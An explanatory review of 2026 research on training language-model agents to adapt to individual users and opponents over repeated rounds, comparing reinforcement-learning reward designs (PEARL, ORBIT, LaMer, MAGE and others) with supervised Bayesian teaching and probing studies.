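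The PEARL study found training on 104 rounds unstable and far too long, so its training series had 20 rounds, with five events in each conflict and five past rounds in view. The agent attempted each series eight times, so a batch of 16 series produced 128 attempts with up to 2,560 decisions. The training objective limits how much the model can change at once. When an action has a positive advantage, the incentive to make a word in it more probable stops at 1.28 times the word's earlier probability, or 12.8% for a word that started at 10%. The whole training took around 40 GPU hours, or about five hours on the study's eight Nvidia H100 processors, which is little computing time by the standards of the field.

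They then tested the agent on series of 104 rounds, five times as long as any it had trained on. It presumably saw 20 past rounds in the test, since the result for the untrained model is identical to its result in the main benchmark, where that was the limit. They compared four versions of the same model:

| Version | Average error rate | Errors in 104 rounds | Error reduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
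| Zero-shot (no training, no hub) | 0.45 | 47 | −0.029 |
| Zero-shot with the hub | 0.41 | 43 | 0.048 |
| SFT (no hub) | 0.27 | 28 | 0.325 |
| PEARL | 0.12 | 12 | 0.761 |

The average error rate fell from 27% to 12%, which is the headline improvement of 55%. GPT-5, a much larger model without special training, was wrong 35% of the time on the same benchmark.

The untrained model with the hub had the same instructions for using it as PEARL, but made only about four fewer errors than the model without it. Li and colleagues conclude that a memory isn't enough if the model hasn't learned to use it, which seems right, at least for a model of this size. The untrained model could open the hub and write in it, so whatever PEARL gained must have come from writing better notes, applying them better or judging the conflicts better in the first place.

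The SFT model's results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe what it learned as static, yet its errors fell by about a third over the year. If an agent never learned and made errors 27% of the time, its errors would rarely fall that much by chance over ten users. The shorter record in the first weeks may explain part of the drop, but the SFT model probably made some use of its history.

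The paper doesn't report error rates for each quarter, but its two published figures allow a rough estimate. If each agent's errors fell by equal steps from quarter to quarter, the SFT model would have made about 8 errors in the first quarter and 6 in the last, and PEARL about 5 and 1. PEARL would have improved more, by roughly four errors against three, but this difference is much smaller than the one between 0.761 and 0.325. PEARL would also have made fewer errors from the first quarter on, as it would under almost any steady decline that fits the published figures. That early lead could come from better habits, faster learning within the first 26 rounds, or both.

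Li and colleagues also plot PEARL's error rate against the number of rounds and note that it falls throughout, while the untrained model's stays flat. But the plot shows the running average, which would keep falling even if the agent learned nothing after March. For instance, if the error rate were 28% in the first quarter and 6.7% in every later quarter, the running average would fall from 28% to 17%, 14% and 12%, and the error reduction rate would still be about 0.76.

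Li and colleagues conclude from these results that adapting to a user requires optimisation over series of many rounds, and that they have validated "the necessity of reinforcement learning for preference adaptation". The comparison shows only that PEARL did much better than an SFT model that had no hub and had learned from each round as a separate example. PEARL differs from that model in having the notes, the bonus for using them, the ranking reward and the credit for later rounds, so the comparison can't show which of these produced the improvement. The most informative addition would be an agent with the same hub and rewards but with γ set to 0, which Li and colleagues don't report. If it did as well as PEARL, rewards for single decisions would be enough.

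### Do the notes survive the round?

The argument for multi-step rewards also depends on whether the hub carries over between rounds, which Li and colleagues describe inconsistently. In the main text, they call the hub persistent and write that it starts empty in the first round. Their pseudocode also empties it only once. In the appendix, however, they write that at each round the hub is "reset to an empty list", and in the same sentence that it "is carried across decision rounds".

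A note from January can help in June if the hub persists, and the return-to-go gives the agent credit for writing it. If the hub is emptied before every round, a note helps only with the next decision, so writing one is little more than thinking before answering. Unless other text the agent wrote carries over, nothing it does in one round could then affect the next, because the record shows the student's real choice whatever the agent does. Rewards from later rounds would then only add noise to the training, and PEARL's good results would not be evidence for rewarding a series of decisions.

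The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues wrote "round" by mistake when they meant a whole series for one user. The agent's instructions begin with fetching "the latest strategies", which would be pointless if there were never any. The researchers' precaution against mixing users within a series also makes more sense if notes last from round to round.

The current version of the paper still contains both descriptions. Li and colleagues published the study in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with the same headline figures, and no released code or independent replication appears to have shown since then which description is correct. The log of a single test series would probably be enough to tell. If the agent lists its strategies at the start of round 2 and gets back what it wrote in round 1, the hub persists.

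## The same case from repeated games, shopping tasks and conversations

The PEARL experiment couldn't isolate the effect of rewarding a whole series of decisions, but experiments with repeated games come closer to doing so. The agent plays the same game several times and has to work out a secret code, a maze or an opponent's habits instead of a person's priorities. Researchers can train one agent on single attempts and another on several attempts in a row, while keeping most other things the same.

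### Three attempts at the same game

Lin and colleagues used their training method, ORBIT, to train Qwen3-8B, a larger version of PEARL's model, on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified blackjack. The agent gets three attempts at each game. Each attempt restarts the game with the same hidden details, and the transcript of earlier attempts stays in the context window. The reward is the number of successful attempts, and training credits everything the agent writes in the three attempts equally.

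Like total regret, this reward weights early and late successes equally. Training can still produce improvement, because an agent that uses what it learned earlier will succeed more often overall.

The researchers then tested the agent on two games that it hadn't trained on. In Maze, it sees only the four neighbouring cells and has nine moves to reach the exit. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per attempt to find a three-digit code made from the digits 1 to 6 without repeats. After each guess, it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the code. There are 120 possible codes and only eight possible replies to a wrong guess, so a perfect player can be sure of solving at most 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 of the codes in one attempt. Given three attempts at the same code, a perfect player would always find it.

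| Success on the third attempt | Untrained | Single-attempt training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The single-attempt agent is a good control because it started from the same model and practised the same five games. If ORBIT had only taught the agent to reason better about puzzles or follow the answer format, single-attempt training should have had much the same effect. It mostly did in Maze, where it accounts for 23 of the 33 points that ORBIT gained. But in Mastermind it left the agent slightly worse than the untrained model, so general practice can't explain ORBIT's result there.

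The two agents still differ in both what they saw during training and how they were rewarded. ORBIT's agent trained with its earlier attempts in view, whereas the single-attempt agent first saw such transcripts in the test and may have done badly because they were unfamiliar. Ruling this out would require an agent that sees its earlier attempts during training but is rewarded only for the current one.

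The agents may also have received different amounts of training signal. GRPO provides no signal when all the rewards in a group are equal. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time and trains in groups of four, the size that Lin and colleagues used. All four rewards are equal in 41% of groups if each reward scores a single attempt, but in only 9% if each counts the successes in three attempts. The three-attempt groups also contain three times as many attempts, and the study doesn't report whether the single-attempt agent got extra attempts to compensate.

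Lin and colleagues also counted the new cells each agent visited in Maze after failing. After one failure, the untrained model visited 1.6 new cells on the next attempt, the single-attempt agent 4.1 and ORBIT's agent 4.7. After two failures, the counts were 0.9, 1.3 and 1.5. They take this as evidence that ORBIT teaches an agent to try something different after a failure. The difference is consistent with that claim, but single-attempt training produced about four fifths of the increase after one failure. Each agent's count also covers only the mazes it failed, and these may differ in difficulty between agents.

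Larger models gained more from ORBIT. As model size increased from 4 to 14 billion parameters, success rose most on the third attempt and least on the first, where the largest model could do worse than a smaller one, possibly because larger models spend the first attempt gathering information. The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on the average of the two games. However, for the size comparison, the researchers picked the version of each model with the best third-attempt success on the test games themselves, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

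### Training the agent to reflect

Jiang and colleagues developed a similar method, LaMer, which gives separate credit to each action. They also train the agent to write a *reflection* after a failed attempt, a short text about what went wrong and what to do next time. Their return for step t of attempt n is:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ_traj g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ_traj² g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

Here gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the return from step t to the end of the current attempt, with later steps discounted by γ_step. The terms g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ and so on are the full returns of later attempts, and γ_traj sets how much they count.

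Suppose success earns a reward of 10. A direct approach succeeds half the time, but if it fails, the agent has learned nothing and will fail again. A scouting approach always fails on the first attempt but succeeds 80% of the time on the second. The direct approach has an expected reward of 5. Scouting has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 × γ_traj, where γ_traj discounts reward from the second attempt. That is 4.8 with γ_traj = 0.6 and 7.2 with γ_traj = 0.9, so training would favour the direct approach in the first case and scouting in the second.

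A value of 0.6 worked best for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and for Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a description. For Minesweeper, 0.9 worked better. The difference between the two puzzles makes sense, since Minesweeper hides the mines and Sokoban shows the whole board from the start.

In LaMer, a reflection gets its reward from the next attempt. PEARL's notes similarly get credit from later decisions, but LaMer credits the reflection separately from the failed attempt before it.

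LaMer's comparison with single-attempt training is fairer than ORBIT's. For each task, LaMer's agent played eight series of up to three attempts, and the single-attempt agent played 24 separate attempts. Both agents used Qwen3-4B and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation. Training LaMer took about twice as long, because attempts in a series have to happen one after another.

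| Tasks solved (%) | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt training, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| Single-attempt training, within three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| The same agent with LaMer's kind of memory | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer's agent starts out worse than the single-attempt agent in Minesweeper and Webshop but ends up well ahead. It solved 40% of the Minesweeper boards it had failed at first on its second attempt, compared with 6% for the single-attempt agent.

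Success within three attempts is an imperfect measure of learning, however. The rate can only rise with more attempts, and an agent that varies its moves at random has three chances to be lucky. Single-attempt training had made the agent's play less varied, so it often repeated its mistakes. LaMer preserved more variety, which could explain part of its lead even if the agent ignored its history. Giving the single-attempt agent the same kind of memory during testing narrowed that lead in Sokoban and Minesweeper but not in Webshop. Removing the memory from LaMer's agent would show more directly how much it learns from earlier attempts, but Jiang and colleagues don't report that test.

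They did train agents with different kinds of memory:

| Solved within three attempts (%) | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone worked best everywhere, which supports the idea that an agent does better with a few sentences of conclusions than with a long transcript. The Sokoban result also suggests that a multi-attempt reward is not enough by itself. An agent trained with the same reward but given only the transcript to read solved 34.8% of the puzzles, while the single-attempt agent solved 44.1%.

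Not all of LaMer's gains come from adaptation, either. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when trained with LaMer, and 6.3% with single-attempt training. But the LaMer-trained model was already ahead on the first attempt, by 17.6% to 5.9%, before it had any history to learn from.

### Adapting to an opponent

In Mastermind and Minesweeper, the agent faces the same puzzle again and can reuse the facts it has uncovered. Calendar conflicts rarely repeat exactly, so the agent has to apply what it knows about the student to new events. Learning an opponent's habits is more like the calendar task, because the same habits show up in different positions.

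In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against a range of opponents in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with a three-card deck. Some tic-tac-toe opponents search ahead, some follow a favourite pattern and some move at random. The poker opponents range from cautious to aggressive. The agent plays the same opponent three times and writes a reflection after each game, but is not told which opponent it faces.

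The reward for each game is the improvement on the game before. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the results, the rewards add up to R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃, so only the last game counts and the agent can use the first two to probe its opponent. The earlier results cancel exactly only without discounting. Yang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6 between games, so the first game's result still has a weight of 0.4 in the discounted sum of the rewards.

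With success counted as 1 and failure as 0, the methods reward the same results quite differently:

| Results of three attempts | ORBIT | LaMer (γ_traj = 0.6) | MAGE (no discount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail, succeed | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Succeed, fail, fail | 1 | 1 (stops after the success) | 0 |
| Succeed every time | 3 | 1 (stops after the success) | 1 |

ORBIT's reward suits the calendar example best because every wrong decision affects the student. If only the last round were rewarded, the agent could experiment on him for months without penalty.

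Against a tic-tac-toe opponent that searches ahead, MAGE's agent reached a success rate of 67.2%. Yang and colleagues also trained agents with LaMer and with single-attempt GiGPO, which reached 60.2% and 41.4%. MAGE's higher score doesn't prove that its agent had identified the opponent. An agent trained against only one fixed opponent did slightly better in the same test, so good general play may be enough to succeed against that program. The poker results are even less informative, because MAGE and single-attempt training both reached 65.6%, and the untrained model reached 64.8% with prompting alone.

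The study also casts some doubt on LaMer, which did worse in these new runs than single-attempt training in Webshop (70.3% against 79.7%), Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and poker (59.4% against 65.6%). The runs weren't exact replications, because Yang and colleagues let the model reason at greater length before each move, an option Jiang and colleagues had switched off. Still, LaMer's earlier 14-point lead in Webshop evidently depends on the set-up.

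Yang and colleagues tried something close to the control that ORBIT lacks. They kept the series of three attempts but rewarded each attempt only for its own result. The agent still improved, though less than MAGE's agent. Rewarding the total over all attempts, as LaMer does, brought the agent nearly level with MAGE's in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but improved it by only about 0.8 points in Webshop. An agent can therefore learn something from its earlier attempts even when they aren't rewarded for later results. Adding that reward can help, but the way it is calculated matters a lot.

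### What methods for individual users reward

Several methods from 2026 train agents directly on people's preferences, usually with simulated users. They differ from PEARL in the time horizon of their rewards.

In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) work with requests such as planning a day in Tokyo, where one user would want museums and another anime shops. They score each attempt separately for general quality and for how well it suits the user. Some users' scores run higher than others', so the researchers' method, PARPO, keeps a running average of each user's preference scores and uses it to set a minimum standard. Suppose the minimum for one user is 3.5, and a group of attempts averages only 3.0. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce an attempt that scored 3.2, but PARPO discourages it.

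The running average carries over from task to task, but no action gets credit for its effect on a later task. The agent also receives the user's profile with the request, so it doesn't have to discover the preferences. It can reuse a library of skills from earlier tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed this library, a combined quality score fell from 0.771 to 0.701, the largest drop in their tests. Replacing PARPO with ordinary GRPO lowered the score to 0.723.

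Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) do hide the preference in *PB-GRPO*. One simulated user is a design student who is worn out because her father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants someone to listen, and she withdraws if the agent gives advice. Each conversation lasts at most eight rounds, and a language model then scores how well the agent met the hidden preference. A good question in round 1 can therefore get credit for satisfaction in round 8.

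The method changes how GRPO scales its advantages. It still compares each conversation with others that start from the same user and opening line, but it divides the difference by a standard deviation calculated over all users with the same type of preference, which is less noisy because it uses more conversations. On 100 new simulated users, the success rate was 64%, compared with 55% for ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, to play the users and judge the conversations, and they didn't check its scores against human opinions. They also don't report whether the agent did better as a conversation went on, so it may partly have learned a style that pleases most of these users from the start.

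Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, look only a few turns ahead. Their simulated user has an emotional state and a cognitive state, and may need comfort at one point and practical guidance at another. For each possible reply, they continue the conversation for a few turns and measure how much both states improve. The reward usually gives more weight to the kind of support the user needs at that moment, but it weights both states equally if one improves while the other gets worse.

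Looking two turns ahead worked better than looking one or three turns ahead. When Bo and colleagues rewarded only the change from one turn to the next, the average user score fell from 79.1 to 75.4. Looking three turns ahead also gave worse results than two, probably because later replies affect the outcome. On most criteria, human judges preferred the agent's conversations to those of the strongest competing method.

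| Study | What the agent has to find out | What earns the reward | How far ahead the reward looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Little, because it gets a profile | General quality and fit with the user | One task |
| Wang and colleagues | A fixed hidden preference | Satisfaction at the end | One conversation of up to eight rounds |
| Bo and colleagues | Needs that change during the conversation | Improvement in the user's state | Two turns |

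These methods support rewarding an agent for the later effects of what it does within a conversation. None of them rewards an agent for learning something in one conversation that helps in the next, so they don't test PEARL's claim about a long series of separate decisions.

### One total or credit along the way

Lin and colleagues give one total reward for a whole series, while PEARL gives credit round by round. A third option is to reward partial progress, such as solving some steps of a task the agent doesn't finish. Two papers from September 2026 reach different conclusions about whether rewarding partial progress is necessary.

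Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that a reward for the final outcome is often enough. The problem with such a reward is that an agent may fail every attempt at a hard task, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure is:

P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, this is 34% for a group of 8 and 81% for a group of 32. Larger groups can therefore supply the missing signal without changing the reward.

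Pu and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. Reducing the group from 32 attempts to 8 lowered the success rate by 16.4 points. Switching from an all-or-nothing reward to partial credit for the share of checks passed lowered it by only 1.8 points. Each version was trained only once, so the 1.8-point difference could be chance. Using smaller groups also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter, so group size was not the only thing that changed. More importantly, they tried partial credit only with groups of 32, and it should help most when groups are small.

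Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, argue that outcome rewards break down as tasks get longer. If a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. They show that the signal-to-noise ratio in training then shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). They instead list the intermediate results in a reference solution and reward each part of an attempt for reaching new ones. An attempt that reaches the final answer gets full credit even if it skipped some intermediate results, so the agent isn't penalised for finding a shortcut.

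They compared these rewards on synthetic maths problems of increasing length:

| Success rate after training | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Partial progress, one total per attempt | 0.758 | 0.334 | 0.089 |
| Partial progress, credit for each part | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |
| A model's judgement of whether each part is logical | 0.329 | 0.075 | 0.080 |

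The outcome reward works well on short problems but hardly at all on longer ones. Credit for each part helps most at 24 steps and doesn't help at 8. The last row shows the risk of rewarding steps that merely look sensible, and PEARL's bonus for using the Strategy Hub carries the same risk.

The two papers are easier to reconcile than they seem, because larger groups are a good solution for tasks that the agent sometimes completes but not for those it almost never does. If an agent gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes 5.8% of eight-step tasks, and a group of 32 attempts contains both successes and failures 85% of the time. The same agent completes only 0.02% of 24-step tasks, so a group of 32 contains both only 0.6% of the time. Raising that to 85% would take about 10,000 attempts per group.

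Researchers also disagree about how finely to divide the credit. Bo and colleagues got better results from judging each reply separately than from giving a whole conversation one score, using the same number of simulated turns. Lin and colleagues prefer a single total. They cite a report on the language model Kimi k1.5, whose developers found that dropping step-by-step credit left the model freer to explore and recover from mistakes. The maths results suggest that length matters here too, and ORBIT's series have only three attempts.

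In the calendar task, every round has its own right answer, so the agent avoids the extreme lack of signal that Fu and colleagues describe. Assigning credit to its notes is harder. Bo and colleagues got their best results by looking two turns ahead, but a useful note about a student's priorities could matter for months. None of these studies varied how far ahead rewards were counted over a long series of separate decisions for the same person.

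## The case for supervised training on the right examples

With reinforcement learning, a model has to discover how to learn about a person. This may be unnecessary if a good teacher already exists. Supporters of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) argue that a model can learn to update its beliefs about a person by copying such a teacher, provided the examples include the guesses the teacher made while it was still unsure. They consider correct answers alone less useful for training, because nobody could have worked out the first few from the evidence available at the time. The main evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues' flight recommendation task.

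### The flight task and its ideal assistant

A simulated traveller makes five bookings. For each booking, the agent sees three flights with their departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which flight the traveller took. The traveller's weight for each feature is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. For price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. This gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations of weights, or 624 without the one in which every weight is 0.

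The teacher is the ideal assistant that Qiu and colleagues also use as a yardstick. After each choice c, it applies Bayes' rule to every candidate set of weights θ:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) × P(θ) / P(c)

P(θ) is the candidate's probability before the choice, and P(c | θ) is the probability that a traveller with weights θ would make choice c. P(c) is the probability of that choice averaged over all candidates. The simulated travellers always take the flight with the highest total, so P(c | θ) is 1 or 0, except when there are ties.

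Suppose a traveller is equally likely to be thrifty or hurried, and only price and duration matter, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights on price and duration are (−1, −0.5) for the thrifty traveller and (−0.5, −1) for the hurried one.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Total for thrifty | Total for hurried | Total with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.60 | −0.90 | −0.75 |
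| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.75 | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −1.20 | −1.05 | −1.13 |

The assistant averages the candidates' weights according to their probabilities, which gives (−0.75, −0.75), and recommends flight 2. The traveller takes flight 1. The thrifty candidate's probability is now 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and the hurried candidate's is 0, so the next recommendation will use only the thrifty weights. With 624 candidates, a single choice leaves at least a third of them possible on average.

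Real people are less consistent. If travellers took their favourite flight 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the same choice would raise the probability of the thrifty candidate only from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05) = 89%. A second such choice would raise it to 98%, while a second choice that matched the other candidate's favourite would return it to 50%. The assistant of Qiu and colleagues doesn't allow for this inconsistency, so one careless booking can permanently rule out a traveller's true weights.

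### Correct answers or good guesses

Qiu and colleagues compared two sets of training examples. In *oracle teaching*, the example answer is always the flight the traveller took. In *Bayesian teaching*, it is the flight the ideal assistant recommended, even when the traveller took a different one. In the example above, oracle teaching gives flight 1 as the answer for the thrifty traveller and flight 2 for the hurried one, although the model has read the same text in both cases. Bayesian teaching gives flight 2 for both and changes the answer only after a traveller's choice provides evidence for doing so.

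They created ten series of bookings for each of the 624 travellers and used them to train three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Training took about an hour per model on four H100 processors. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after one choice and after five (58% and 81% for the ideal assistant):

| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
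| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The trained models improved gradually over the rounds in between. Most of the larger untrained models improved only a little. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, went from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B was an exception and went from 45% to 58%. Its gain was bigger than that of human volunteers in the assistant's role, who went from 39% to 47%.

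A fixed rule can't explain the trained models' results. For every traveller who likes cheap flights, another likes expensive ones just as much, so no fixed rule can be right much more than a third of the time. A model that is right 57% of the time after seeing one of a traveller's choices must be using that choice. The flight task is therefore better evidence of updating than the calendar task, where a good rule of thumb could suit most users.

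The oracle-trained models improved by 10 to 14 percentage points between the first choice and the fifth, so even correct answers can teach a model to adapt. PEARL's SFT baseline also learned from correct answers, so it tests the weaker kind of supervised training.

The training examples covered all 624 travellers, and the test used the same travellers with new flights, so it doesn't show how the models would handle preferences they weren't trained on.

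### Why the guesses teach more

In theory, a model could learn the same thing from correct answers. SFT trains a model to give each answer its true probability given the preceding text. With unlimited examples, a model trained on correct answers would learn how likely the traveller is to take each flight given the earlier choices, and the flight it rated most likely would be the best possible guess. But each correct answer is only a noisy sign of those probabilities. From the second round on, the Bayesian assistant's guess depends almost entirely on what the model has just read, so one example is enough to show the right response to that history. Bayesian teaching may therefore be a more efficient way to teach the same thing. Qiu and colleagues' finding that training on more examples brought no significant improvement counts against this explanation, though they don't say whether they tried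 it with both kinds of teaching.

They did test two other explanations on Gemma. One is that any wrong answer helps, because it stops a model from memorising its examples. They replaced 40% of the oracle's answers, roughly the assistant's own error rate, with random wrong ones. Gemma's final accuracy was then only 45%, so the assistant's errors must help because they are reasonable.

The other explanation is that the assistant started from the correct assumption that every taste is equally common. Qiu and colleagues instead gave it two wrong assumptions, one taken from untrained Gemma's expectations about travellers and the other the reverse of those expectations. Gemma still reached 71% and 66%, compared with 61% under oracle teaching. This matters in practice because nobody knows in advance how common each taste is.

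Training also had to teach Gemma to apply preferences it was given, which the untrained model evidently couldn't do. It was right only 38% of the time even when the researchers put the ideal assistant's estimate of the traveller's preferences into its context window. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy to just 39%, and extending the series to 30 rounds left it at 37%. Some of the gain from SFT must therefore come from learning to compare flights by a given set of weights, though a model also has to infer those weights before it can use that skill.

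Examples that spelled out the assistant's beliefs helped further. Gemma reached 55% when it learned only to state the traveller's likely preferences. It reached 78% when it also learned to recommend flights, close to the assistant's 81%.

### Hotels, shopping and real travellers

Qiu and colleagues then tested the flight-trained models on tasks they hadn't trained on. In one, the model recommends hotels by distance, price, rating and amenities. In the other, it recommends real products to simulated shoppers with goals such as "machine washable" or "size XL". These are the percentages of correct recommendations after five rounds:

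| Task and model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels, Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Shopping, Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that such training can turn models "from static pattern-matchers into adaptive agents". The hotel results support this claim, although the hotel task has the same structure as the flight task. Shopping is a harder test because the products have long descriptions and nobody has listed all the possible goals. Bayesian teaching helped there too, but Qwen's three-point advantage over oracle teaching wasn't statistically significant. The three models did better still when trained directly on shopping data, scoring 81% to 84%.

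The researchers also asked 500 people to state their flight preferences and then choose from five sets of flights. The trained models' accuracy rose from round to round. The untrained models began well, because most people like cheap flights, but didn't improve. Only about 60% of the participants' choices matched their stated preferences, which limited every method's accuracy. The Bayesian-trained models did better than the ideal assistant here, probably because they had not exactly copied its strict rule for eliminating candidates. But they outperformed the untrained models in only some of the three model families. When most people want similar things and the agent sees only a handful of choices, a sensible fixed assumption about what people want can work about as well as updating.

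### What changed inside the models

A model could match the ideal assistant's recommendations without working in a similar way, so Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the steps of Bayes' rule inside the three versions of Gemma. In the fifth round, the Bayesian-trained version's recommendations matched the ideal assistant's 84% of the time and the oracle-trained version's matched 69% of the time. The untrained version stayed close to the 33% expected by chance.

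As in the shuffling test, agreement didn't change significantly when the researchers replaced one of the traveller's choices with a random one. It fell when three choices were random, as they had expected, because the evidence then leaves the assistant unsure. The Bayesian-trained version also made more reasonable mistakes. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained version.

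To look for beliefs, they used *probes*, simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Here the probes estimated the probability of each possible weight, for instance that the traveller strongly prefers short flights. They measured the divergence between the probe's estimate and the assistant's belief, where 0 means that the two are identical. Treating all weights as equally likely gives a divergence of about 0.66. The lowest divergence was 0.40 for the oracle-trained version and 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained one, while the untrained version did no better than equal probabilities.

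Information inside a model doesn't necessarily affect its output. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore overwrote part of the model's internal state with an average state from cases in which the traveller had, for example, a strong dislike of long flights. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when, and only when, the assistant's would have. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5 on this test. The Bayesian-trained version scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained version 0.52, so only the Bayesian-trained version clearly acts on its beliefs.

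Giving each version the other's beliefs raised the oracle-trained version's score from 0.52 to 0.61 and lowered the Bayesian-trained version's from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore improve the score, but the model also has to be able to use them.

In another experiment, the researchers took the beliefs that the probes had read from each model and used the assistant's own formula to calculate the best flight. The resulting choices agreed with the assistant's 86% of the time for the Bayesian-trained version and 78% for the oracle-trained version. This narrowed the gap between the two from 15 points to 8, so about half of the original gap seems to come from the quality of the beliefs and half from how well each model uses them.

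These internal results are strongest for Gemma. The overwriting experiment had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, although Qwen also learned to make better recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose which layers and words to overwrite based on what worked best in the Bayesian-trained Gemma, which may have put the oracle-trained version at a disadvantage.

They also tested whether the model keeps a running belief or rereads all the evidence for each decision. Blocking the connections needed to reread earlier rounds reduced agreement from 84% to 56%, while blocking those needed for a running belief reduced it only to 68%. The model thus seems to rely more on rereading. According to the PEARL study, rereading should fail over a long series, but five rounds are too few to test this.

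### Teaching a model what to ask and what to write down

In the flight task, the agent sees the traveller's choice whatever it recommends. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) studies tasks in which the agent must ask questions to get evidence. The teacher is a small program that tracks the probability of each candidate and asks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty. If eight equally likely candidates remain, a yes-or-no question that splits them four against four has an expected gain of 1 bit, compared with 0.54 bits for one that splits them one against seven.

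The researchers recorded the teacher working on invented problems and trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy it in three tasks. In the first, the model tests 18 inputs to work out three hidden logic circuits, whose complete behaviour can be written as 24 ones and zeros. In the second, it asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others. The user scores films with eight hidden weights, much like the travellers. The third task resembles Wordle, with a secret word from a list of 40.

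One model was trained to copy only the teacher's questions and final decisions. Another was also trained to write out the teacher's current belief before each step. For films, it wrote the estimated weights and, before the recommendation, a score for every film. For words, it checked each remaining candidate letter by letter.

| Result on new problems | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and written belief | Teacher |
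|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| User's best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

With written beliefs, the recommended film ranked about fifth out of 40 in the user's own order, while a random pick would rank about 20th. The model also beat the best published results for general-purpose models on circuits and films, but those results came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that had no special training for these puzzles and was given different prompts.

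Writing out the belief made little difference in the circuit task because the test results are already parts of the answer. In the film task, the model still has to turn the user's answers into weights and the weights into a recommendation. The model that copied only actions mostly failed at this stage. Giving it the teacher's questions barely helped, but calculating the best recommendation from the answers to its own questions recovered much of the teacher's success.

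PEARL argues for reinforcement learning partly because it is hard to know in advance what a good note looks like. In these tasks, though, a program can calculate the note, and SFT can teach a model to write it. The comparison doesn't show that the belief itself helps, because the film model also wrote out its scores and the word model also wrote out its letter checks. Spelling out the calculation did clearly matter. A model trained on an earlier version of the word task, which listed the remaining words without the letter checks, needed 31.9 attempts on average, no better than an untrained model.

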